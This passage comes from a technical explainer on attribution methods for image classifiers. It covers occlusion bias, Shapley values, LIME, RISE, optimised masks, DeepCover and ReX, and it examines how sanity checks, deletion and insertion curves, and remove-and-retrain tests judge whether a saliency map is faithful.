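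Masked training of ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, but the more fundamental objection is that it produces a different network. Explaining that network does little to show why a deployed classifier made a mistake, since the two may rely on different evidence. Training on many images of dogs with covered faces encourages a network to use paws and tails, so covering the face will lower its score less. The same objection applies to scoring maps by retraining. Masked training makes the most sense when developers deploy the network they trained that way.

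Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper correction, called MCal, that leaves the network untouched and adjusts only its output. If $z$ is the list of class scores for a masked image, the corrected scores are

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the network's answer for the original as often as possible. This training problem is convex, like that of a linear probe. Because the bias grows with the masked area, they recommend separate corrections for different amounts of masking. Each correction needs only 20 numbers for four kinds of brain scan, but would need about a million for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Having so many makes overfitting more likely, so they suggest simpler versions of $W$ for such cases.

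On medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture to ignore the missing parts. Sridhar and colleagues infer that the bias is often superficial. Their comparison weakens this inference slightly, because a single correction for all amounts of masking usually did worse than retraining.

It is less clear how much the correction improves a map. With an occluder of fixed size, the constants $b$ shift every value in a map of class scores by the same amount, so only $W$ can change the pattern. The training target is also questionable because it rewards recovering the original answer even when the mask has hidden the tumour. An occlusion experiment should record a change of answer in that case. After the correction, LIME gave less weight to patches at the borders of the brain scans. That looks more sensible medically, but if the uncorrected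 network did respond to the borders, the corrected map would hide this.

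## Regions that matter jointly, and masks designed to find them

Even with a perfect fill, covering one patch at a time can mislead, because regions can affect a score jointly. Suppose two networks recognise a car by its headlights. Let $a$ and $b$ stand for the left and right headlight, each worth 1 when visible and 0 when covered. The first network's score is the larger of $a$ and $b$, and the second's is the smaller.

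| Covered | Score $\max(a,b)$ | Score $\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Left headlight | 1 | 0 |
| Right headlight | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The first network gives its full score when at least one headlight is visible. Covering either one alone changes nothing, so the occlusion map is blank even though the score depends only on the headlights. The second network gives its full score only when both are visible, as in the $\min(x_1,x_2)$ example for integrated gradients. Covering either one lowers the score by 1, so the two single effects add up to 2, twice the effect of covering both.

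A larger occluder solves the first problem only if both headlights fit under it. Otherwise the experimenter can cover two places at once and compare the joint drop with the separate ones:

$$I_{AB}=D(A\cup B)-D(A)-D(B)$$

This is 1 for the first network, −1 for the second and 0 when the effects simply add up. An occluder with 169 positions has 14,196 pairs of positions, so testing every pair takes many runs of the network. Testing pairs would still miss evidence that appears three times in a photograph.

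### Shapley values

The Shapley value applies the averaging of the Shapley-Shubik method to image regions. Start with everything covered, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and record how much the score rises when region $i$ appears. Averaged over all orders, this gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ regions and $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. In the first network, a headlight raises the score by 1 if it appears first and by 0 if it appears second, so its value is 0.5. In the second network it adds 0 if it appears first and 1 if it appears second, which also averages 0.5.

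Averaging produces values that always add up to the difference between the score of the full image and that of the fully covered one, and it credits redundant evidence that single-patch occlusion would miss. But it gives the two networks identical values even though they behave in opposite ways, so someone who sees 0.5 on a headlight can't tell whether covering it alone would remove the whole score or none of it. Repetition also dilutes the values. If any one of ten patches is enough for the full score, each receives only 0.1.

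Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every combination of regions. A photograph divided into a 7 by 7 grid has $2^{49}$ combinations, which would take nearly 18,000 years to score at 1,000 images a second. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes SHAP as a family of techniques that estimate the values instead. One of them, KernelSHAP, builds on LIME.

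### Regions that suffice and regions whose removal changes the answer

The headlight networks are easier to describe with two separate questions. What is the smallest region that preserves a network's answer when everything else is covered (a sufficient region)? And what is the smallest region whose removal changes the answer when everything else stays visible?

| | $\max(a,b)$ | $\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
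| Smallest region that suffices | either headlight | both headlights |
| Smallest region whose removal destroys the answer | both headlights | either headlight |

Suppose that revealing more of an image never lowered the network's score. Then any region whose removal destroys the answer would have to overlap every region that is sufficient on its own, because a sufficient region left intact would preserve the answer. This holds only roughly for real networks, which can give part of a photograph a higher score than the whole.

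Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a starfish in which their tool, ReX, found four separate regions, each enough on its own for the network to label the image "starfish". Hiding one region leaves the other three, so a small sliding occluder may never change the label. An experimenter would probably have to damage all four to change it.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a smallest set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search for these sets in 5,000 ImageNet photographs using beam search, which pursues only the few most promising combinations at each step. In about 80% of the photographs, a set covering no more than 20% of the pixels was enough. About 30% had more than one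 sufficient set, counting sets as different if they shared at most one patch. Beam search can miss sets, so the true share may be higher. Both figures also depend on the coarse grid and on how the network responds to a mostly hidden image.

Methods also differ in what they count as "the same answer." ReX requires only the same top label. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) blurs everything outside the chosen superpixels and requires at least 90% of the original score. Valois and colleagues require the features just before the classifier to stay nearly the same. Stricter criteria tend to produce larger regions, because a network might still label an image "dog" from an ear alone, but with lower confidence and different features.

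### Removing segments until the label changes

In an early attempt to find a sufficient region, Zhou and colleagues simplified scenes by repeatedly deleting the segment that mattered least. To limit artificial outlines, they edited the images in gradient space, using a computer graphics technique that works on differences between neighbouring pixels.

They used both automatic segments and segments that people had outlined and named. The named segments made it possible to count which objects survived:

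| Scene | Objects in the simplified images |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

Walls are presumably visible in most bedroom photographs, so the low figure for walls suggests that the network can usually recognize a bedroom without them. The 87% for beds is good evidence that a bed is typically part of a combination of objects that is enough for the network to recognize the room. But hiding the bed in an otherwise complete bedroom might not change the label, since the pillows, lamps and curtains could be enough together.

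The procedure takes a moderate amount of computation. A photograph with 30 segments needs at most 465 runs, because the procedure tests 30 removals in the first step, 29 in the second and so on. But choosing the least harmful removal at each step can leave more segments than necessary. Suppose the bedroom score is the larger of the bed's evidence, which is 5, and the combined evidence of a pillow and a lamp, which contribute 3 each. The strongest rival label has a score of 4. The full image scores 6. Removing the bed leaves the score at 6, whereas removing the pillow or the lamp lowers it to 5, so the procedure deletes the bed first. It ends with the pillow and the lamp, although the bed alone would have been enough.

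### LIME's linear fit

LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for randomly covered copies of a photograph, samples combinations instead of following one path. Its weights minimise

$$\sum_m \pi_m\Big(f(x_m)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_{mi}\Big)^2$$

Here $f(x_m)$ is the network's output for copy $m$, $w_i$ is the weight of superpixel $i$, and $z_{mi}$ is 1 if that superpixel is visible in the copy and 0 otherwise. The factor $\pi_m$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original.

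For the headlight networks, a fit that gives all four combinations equal influence assigns each headlight a weight of 0.5 in both cases, just as Shapley values do. The linear model misses every actual score by 0.25, so reporting the size of the errors would show readers that the regions interact. Giving more influence to lightly covered copies moves the weights towards the single-patch occlusion results, which are 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. The choice of $\pi_m$ can therefore change an explanation considerably.

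In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object that LIME's linear approximation may not faithfully represent a sufficiently complex network, even close to one image, and that its superpixels may not capture the right regions. LIME never subdivides superpixels, so if a small tumour shares one with healthy tissue, both get the same weight. Chockler and colleagues cite a brain scan study by Blake and colleagues (2025) in which medically meaningless segments hampered LIME.

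The amount of computation depends on the number of copies. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 per photograph, the default in LIME's code. With 50 superpixels there are more than $10^{15}$ combinations, so 1,000 copies cover only a tiny fraction of them. That is still enough to estimate a linear model with 51 parameters, but the sample may miss a rare combination that matters.

### RISE and random soft masks

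RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, needs neither superpixels nor a linear model. It covers the photograph with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which that pixel was visible:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb E\big(f(x\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E(M)}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a pixel, $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask and $\mathbb E(M)$ is the average visibility of a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues generate the masks in three steps:

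1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones, each with a probability of one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth interpolation, so that the edges fade gradually.
3. Cut out an area of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset.

Covering pixels independently would give far more possible masks and could create patterns that themselves disturb the network. The coarse grid and soft edges reduce both problems, but they leave many pixels dimmed rather than fully hidden. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that RISE's value for a pixel is exactly the mean prediction when that pixel is included, but only if one ignores the enlargement step, which produces the dimmed pixels.

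Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. For one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also predicted "cow". RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. The map makes the error easier to investigate, though it can't confirm that explanation.

RISE values are easy to misread because an irrelevant region gets the average score over all masks, not zero. Suppose masks hide each headlight independently half the time. In the first network, each headlight gets 1 and an irrelevant patch of road gets 0.75. In the second, each headlight gets 0.5 and the road gets 0.25. The gap is 0.25 in both networks, so the two maps look the same after rescaling.

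Random sampling also adds noise. Among 8,000 masks, the number that show a given pixel typically differs from the expected 4,000 by about 45. The formula divides by this expected number, not the actual one, so the map would fluctuate by about 1% even if the network gave every masked image the same score. Halving such noise takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some maps are noisy, especially for images with objects of varying sizes, and describe the method as computationally heavy.

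### Optimised masks

If the network's gradients are available, an experimenter can search for a good mask directly. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), by Fong and Vedaldi, introduced this approach, which also forms part of Fong's thesis. In simplified form, their objective is

$$\min_m\; f_c\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot b\big)+\lambda_1\sum_u\big(1-m(u)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|^{\beta}$$

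The mask $m$ has a value between 0 (covered) and 1 (visible) at every pixel $u$, $f_c$ is the score or probability of the class, and $b$ is the baseline. The first term rewards masks that lower the output. The second penalises covering a large area, and the third penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The method starts from an initial mask, then repeatedly runs the altered image through the network, computes the gradient with respect to the mask, and adjusts the mask slightly.

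Without the third term, the search can exploit the network's sensitivity to tiny patterns. It may dim a scatter of pixels that sharply lowers the dog score but leaves the dog clearly visible to a person. Such a mask reveals a weakness of the network without locating the evidence it uses to recognise the dog. Fong and Vedaldi also optimise a coarse mask and enlarge it. They shift the image slightly between evaluations so that the mask has to work for more than one exact alignment of pixels.

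The headlight networks show what the area penalty does. Ignore the smoothness term and let $\lambda_1$ be 0.1 per headlight:

| Mask | Objective for $\max(a,b)$ | Objective for $\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Covers nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Covers one headlight | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Covers both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best mask for the first network covers both headlights, a combination that single-patch occlusion could not reveal. For the second network it covers only one, and the choice between left and right is arbitrary, so a blank area in such a map doesn't mean that the area is unimportant. The objective can also be reversed, to keep the score high while showing as little of the image as possible. This finds sufficient regions, and the arbitrary choice then occurs in the first network.

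The best mask also depends on the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.6, the best mask for the first network covers nothing, because hiding both headlights adds a penalty of 1.2 and lowers the score by only 1. Extremal perturbations, a later method in Fong's thesis, replace this penalty with a fixed area. An experimenter can then compare the best masks of several sizes without guessing how much the score should fall for each covered pixel.

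A run of 300 adjustments takes about 600 forward and backward passes through the network, comparable to an ordinary occlusion map. The search may also stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps but a very different mask would do better. In the first network, covering one headlight alone does not help, so a poor starting mask can prevent the search from finding the joint effect.

### Building up a sufficient set with DeepCover and ReX

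DeepCover needs no gradients. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) borrowed its method of ranking pixels from software testing, where programmers look for lines of code that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. An explanation in DeepCover is a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network to give the original label when all other pixels are set to a background colour.

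DeepCover first makes 2,000 copies of the photograph with random pixels masked. If a copy keeps the label, the next one has more pixels masked, and if it loses the label, the next one has fewer. This keeps the two outcomes roughly balanced. The tool then ranks the pixels by how closely their visibility goes together with the label. With the kept label as the event of interest, one of its four measures, called Ochiai, is

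$$\frac{n_{\text{visible, kept}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{kept}}\;n_{\text{visible}}}}$$

Suppose 1,000 of the copies keep the label and a certain pixel is visible in 1,000 copies. If 900 of those also keep the label, the pixel scores 0.9. An irrelevant pixel would be visible in about 500 of the copies that keep the label and would score 0.5. (Sun and colleagues' printed definition puts the copies that lost the label in the numerator, which would rank the least useful pixels first if taken literally.)

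Finally, DeepCover starts from a blank image and adds pixels in ranked order until the network gives the original label again. It stops after one headlight for the first headlight network and after both for the second, a difference that is lost in averaging.

The resulting set of pixels is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal. In the bedroom example, if the pillow ranks first and the bed second, the procedure returns both, although the bed alone would be enough. Sun and colleagues expect such redundancy to be small and cite research suggesting that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. An extra pixel does little harm, but it could mislead a reader who treats every pixel in the set as necessary.

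In a test of VGG16 on 1,000 photographs, DeepCover explained nearly 40% of the photographs with no more than 10% of the pixels, about twice as many as the next-best method, extremal perturbations. Cutting the number of copies from 2,000 to 200 enlarged the explanations by only 3% of the image on average. In a photograph that another network correctly labelled "cowboy hat", the explanation lay on the wearer's face and not on the hat. The face was therefore enough for the label, but the hat might have been enough too, because finding one sufficient set of pixels doesn't rule out others.

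The later tools in this line of work rank regions by a causal measure called responsibility. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) define it as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other regions that must be covered, without changing the answer, before covering this region changes it. In the first headlight network, covering one headlight changes the answer only once the other is covered, so $k=1$ and its responsibility is 1/2. In the second, covering one headlight is enough to change the answer, so $k=0$ and its responsibility is 1.

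ReX uses a different definition, sufficient responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the region. A headlight scores 1 in the first network and 1/2 in the second, the reverse of its scores under the earlier definition. Unlike Shapley values, both definitions distinguish the two networks, but a responsibility of 1/2 has opposite meanings under them.

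Computing either measure exactly would again require testing too many combinations. ReX therefore divides the photograph at random into four rectangles and tests combinations of them, of which there are only 15. It subdivides the rectangles that help to keep the label and repeats the test until they contain fewer than 10 pixels. It averages the results from 20 random starting divisions, then adds pixels in ranked order, as DeepCover does. With only one starting division, an object in the centre of the image might fall equally into all four rectangles, making the ranking uninformative.

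In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, ReX found that the rear tyre was sufficient by itself for the network's classification. The front tyre was sufficient only with a small piece of the rear one. A method that looks for one connected region could miss this second explanation.

Chockler and colleagues compared explanation sizes on ImageNet photographs by adding pixels in the order of each method's map until the label returned. The figures are average percentages of the image:

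| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX has the smallest regions for all three networks, but the comparison favours it because it is built to find a small sufficient set. All the tools ran with default settings, so KernelSHAP's poor result may be due more to too few samples than to a fault of Shapley values. Nearly every method gives larger regions for the vision transformer, which suggests a difference in the network itself or in its response to masked images.

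Very small explanations also need caution. ReX finds that the network can label a ladybird photograph with less than 1% of its pixels visible. This accurately describes the network's behaviour on an almost blank image, but the label may depend on much more in the full photograph. The definition even allows an empty explanation if the network gives the blank image the same label.

ReX took about 6 seconds per image including the final step, while RISE took about 10 seconds for the map alone and gradient-based methods about 3.

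Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, divide an image into sufficient and necessary parts and find that networks differ in their patterns of both. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) informally describes a complete explanation as one that is both sufficient and necessary, and minimally so. For both headlight networks, the complete explanation is the pair of headlights. It therefore includes all the evidence, but the smaller sets are also needed to show whether the parts are alternatives or work only together.

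### Learning one ranking for every mask size

An optimised mask identifies the regions that matter jointly for one size or one penalty, and each new size needs a new search. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a single ranking to work at all sizes. They rank components inside language models, but their definition of an intervention also covers a model's inputs, so the same procedure could rank the patches that enter a vision transformer.

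Every patch $i$ would start with a learned score $s_i$ of zero. At each training step, the procedure draws a random budget $k$, the number of patches that may stay visible, and sets the visibility of each patch to

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i+c_k)}},\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

The constant $c_k$ makes the visibilities add up to $k$. Content from a second input fills the hidden share of each patch. The procedure then runs the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

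For example, three patches with scores of 2, 0 and −2 have visibilities of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when the budget $k=1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k=2$. Increasing $k$ makes every patch more visible without changing their order. The masks are nested like Russian dolls, hence the name. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, training separate masks for a range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation.

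Nesting also restricts the ranking. In the bedroom example, the best single segment is the bed, with a score of 5, and the best pair is the pillow and the lamp, with a score of 6. No ranking can begin with the bed and have the pillow and lamp as its first two entries. Redundancy causes a similar problem. In the first headlight network, once one headlight is ranked first, the other adds nothing at any budget, so it may rank no higher than a patch of road.

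## Testing whether a map shows what the network used

Zeiler and Fergus's map of the Pomeranian looks right because it marks the dog's face, where a person would also look. But this agreement is only weak evidence that the map shows what the network used. If a network relied on the lawn, a correct map would mark the lawn and look wrong to a person. A method that doesn't use the network at all can also mark the dog.

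*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness. An edge detector needs no training and no classifier, yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to the maps from some attribution methods. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a picture may assume the outline is why the network chose the label "bird".

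They also showed how edges get into a gradient map. Take a network with a single filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights, followed by rectification and a sum over all positions. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if not. In an evenly coloured region all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge some units are on and others off, and the gradient differs. The edge therefore shows up even if the weights are random numbers.

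### Scrambling the weights

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by randomizing its weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input. After each step they computed the maps again and compared them with the originals. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

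The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps throughout, even when every weight was random. Measured by the similarity metric SSIM, however, the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to their originals as the maps from the two methods that failed the test, so the result depends partly on how the maps are compared.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after several steps, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. The reason is that the method multiplies gradients by the image. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 9, 8) and the gradients are random:

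| Random gradients | Gradient times image |
|---|---|
| (−3, 5, 2, −4) | (0, 0, 18, −32) |
| (4, 1, −5, 3) | (0, 0, −45, 24) |

The signs have nothing in common, but a picture of the magnitudes highlights the last two pixels both times. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero after randomizing only the last layer. Every method in the study that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass was sensitive to the randomization.

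In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels. Their network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones, so it had learned nothing about the relation between a digit's shape and its name. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for its label.

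### Objections to the randomisation test

A map can look the same for a trained network and a random one for a legitimate reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. They therefore deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On this task, the trained network's guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

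Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement as well. Their main target is SSIM, which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. Where both maps have the same mean, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two maps, var the variance of each and $c$ a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and $c$ is 0.0009. Two identical maps score 1, two maps with a correlation of 0.5 score 0.51, and two maps of pure noise score 0.01. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that draws random dots gets an almost perfect result. Plain gradients are noisy, and some of their success may come from that.

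Their other objection is that a partly scrambled network can still behave somewhat like the original. Suppose the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the scrambled upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no $g$ can respond to it either, so a faithful map has to leave that pixel blank both before and after scrambling. When Binder and colleagues scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, grass and the surface of a lake were unimportant in both maps. In ResNet-34, whose connections skip over some layers, scrambling a single layer left the class scores correlated with the original ones.

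This explains why a good map may change only partly while the lower layers are intact, but not why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same in a network with no trained weights left. Yona and Greenfeld's objection is the better defence in that case, and it depends on the choice of images.

Binder and colleagues also noted a conflict between tests. They replaced patches of 15 pixels with blurred content, in the order given by each map, and recorded the network's output. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result. An edge detector might also do fairly well, because blurring the contours of the main object damages most of the information any classifier could use.

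So the test can rule out a method if the images are suitable, but passing it doesn't prove that a method works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still sometimes claim more than the test can show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled a patch-based transformer, found little similarity between the maps from before and after, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a map of random dots would also have passed the test.

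Checking whether a map depends on the network's weights is of little use for occlusion, because an occlusion map consists of changes in the network's own output and so almost certainly depends on them. The check doesn't test whether the map assigns the right importance to each region.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A more direct test treats the map's ranking of regions as a prediction. If the ranking is correct, removing the top-ranked regions should quickly lower the network's score, and adding them to an empty image should quickly raise it. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the curves that record these changes, called deletion and insertion. Experimenters usually report the area under each curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

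Take a car photograph with four patches: a left headlight, a right headlight, a wheel and some road. Let the network's output be 0.7 if at least one headlight is visible, plus 0.2 if the wheel is visible. The road contributes nothing. The full image scores 0.9 and the empty one 0. With five measurements joined by straight lines, three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
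|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, wheel, road | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.39 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.69 |
| left, wheel, right, road | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.51 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.74 |
| wheel, left, right, road | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.46 | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.61 |

Ranking both headlights first gives the best deletion score, because the output collapses only when both are gone. For insertion, the wheel should come second, since another headlight adds nothing. No ranking is best on both tests, so a method can look better or worse depending on which curve its inventors report.

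The last ranking comes from single-patch occlusion. Covering either headlight alone changes nothing, so the wheel comes first with 0.2 and the other three patches tie at zero. The table breaks this tie in the map's favor. Placing the road second would raise the deletion area to 0.64, even though the map would be the same.

Using deletion to judge an occlusion map is circular. The map's top patch is the one whose removal lowers the output most. If the test uses the same patches and the same fill, its first step repeats a measurement already in the map, and no other method can do better at that step. The test also repeats the map's errors. When MathWorks' grey square made a network label a French horn a "notebook", an occlusion map would have marked the covered spot as important, and a deletion test with grey squares would have confirmed it. Testing with another fill and another patch size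 makes the comparison fairer. The same caution applies to RISE, which ranks pixels by the outputs for masked images and comes from the paper that proposed the curves.

Missingness bias affects every method in such a test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the output may change because the network never saw images with missing parts during training.

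### How one scoring rule is built

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, offer a recent example of such a score. They propose BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that keeps the evidence against a class as negative values. To test it, they set the 196 patches of an image to zero one at a time, once from the most to the least important and once in the reverse order. The score is the difference between the two areas:

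$$\text{Faithfulness}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}}$$

A random ranking scores zero on average, because on average the two orders are equally harmful. If the fill is the same, removing patches from the bottom of the ranking produces the same images as inserting them from the top, so the score equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. The three rankings of the car photograph score 0.30, 0.225 and 0.15.

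For ImageNet photographs, Su and Luo report these averages over five random seeds:

| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, LRP passes the class score backwards in shares, and AGCAM combines attention with gradients. BiCAM has the best difference, and Su and Luo report that its lead over each rival is statistically significant. But AGCAM scores best, slightly ahead of BiCAM, on the deletion curve, where the most important patches are removed first. BiCAM's lead comes from the other order, where the least important patches are removed first. Negative values may explain this, since a map that has them can rank the patches that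 harm the class lowest, and removing those first helps to keep the answer.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tackles the problem of unfamiliar images with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with a constant value.
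3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
4. Repeat this for other shares and other methods.

The new network was trained on images with flat grey areas, so these are no longer unfamiliar input. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels carried information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. On artificial data, accuracy stayed level, as expected, until 75% of the inputs had been removed and removal reached the informative ones.

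Because ROAR retrains the network, it no longer tests the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original network used. Suppose the original network recognises cars by their left headlight alone. A correct map marks that headlight, but when the experimenter removes it from every picture, the new network learns to use the right one. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct map gets a bad score. The ROAR paper acknowledges that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy might not drop until all of them are removed.

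Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The original procedure repeats each training five times. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three repetitions for eight methods at five removal levels, a total of 120 trainings. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, because ImageNet would have taken too long. Integrated gradients did poorly there despite satisfying completeness and sensitivity, while Grad-CAM did well.

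Blur may help explain that result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, when pixels were removed according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy held up until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best. The researchers suspected that smooth maps have an advantage, so they smoothed the maps from their own method, and its score rose to match those two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

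A plausible reason is that scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours. A dog's nose is still recognisable with every other pixel removed, but removing a solid patch of the same area hides it. Removing pixels can also add information. If a map follows the dog's contour exactly, the grey hole is dog-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape.

### Planted cues

None of these tests compares a map with a known right answer. An experimenter can create such an answer by building a dataset in which a chosen feature determines the label, training a network on it, and confirming that the network relies on that feature. The experimenter can then check whether the map highlights the feature.

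Yona and Greenfeld tested this with pairs of pictures. One half of each pair came from a group of five ImageNet categories that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label always named the picture from the first group, so the other half was useless for the task. They adapted a ResNet18 network to the pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. For a pair of espresso and baboon, the gradient and guided backpropagation maps then marked only the espresso. Before this training, the maps marked both halves, both in an untrained network and in one trained on ordinary ImageNet labels.

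They tried the same idea with digits that had a rectangle or a circle added. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and each was right 99% of the time. Each network's maps marked the object it was trained to name. This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least when the alternatives are separate objects. The evidence consists of example maps, so it gives no error rate for the maps.

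The planted feature in these experiments was a legitimate cue, because the label depended on it, but anyone debugging a classifier is looking for a false one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises cars by the highway behind them. One can test for this by swapping backgrounds between categories and checking whether the network's predicted labels change with the background. If they do, a correct map should mark the highway.

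A person who already suspects that the network used the highway can check that part of the map, but noticing the cue without that suspicion is much harder. A car stands on the road, so a coarse bright area over the wheels and the asphalt seems to mark only the car. A person has to notice that the bright area extends past the car, think of the road as a possible cue, and then test it. Some cues, such as the blur that affected Jacobs and colleagues' lens-finding networks, can't show up as a region. Finding a known, planted cue therefore gives little assurance that a map will expose an unknown one.

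### Object outlines and expert markings

Large photograph collections often come with outlines or boxes around the objects, so it is easy to score maps by how well they match these markings. Two common scores are intersection over union and the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest pixel falls on the object.

These scores measure plausibility, because a map scores well for marking the object whether or not the network used it. If a network uses the meadow to recognise cows, an accurate map scores near zero and an edge detector may score well. A high score is good evidence of faithfulness only when we have independent reason to believe the network relies on the object.

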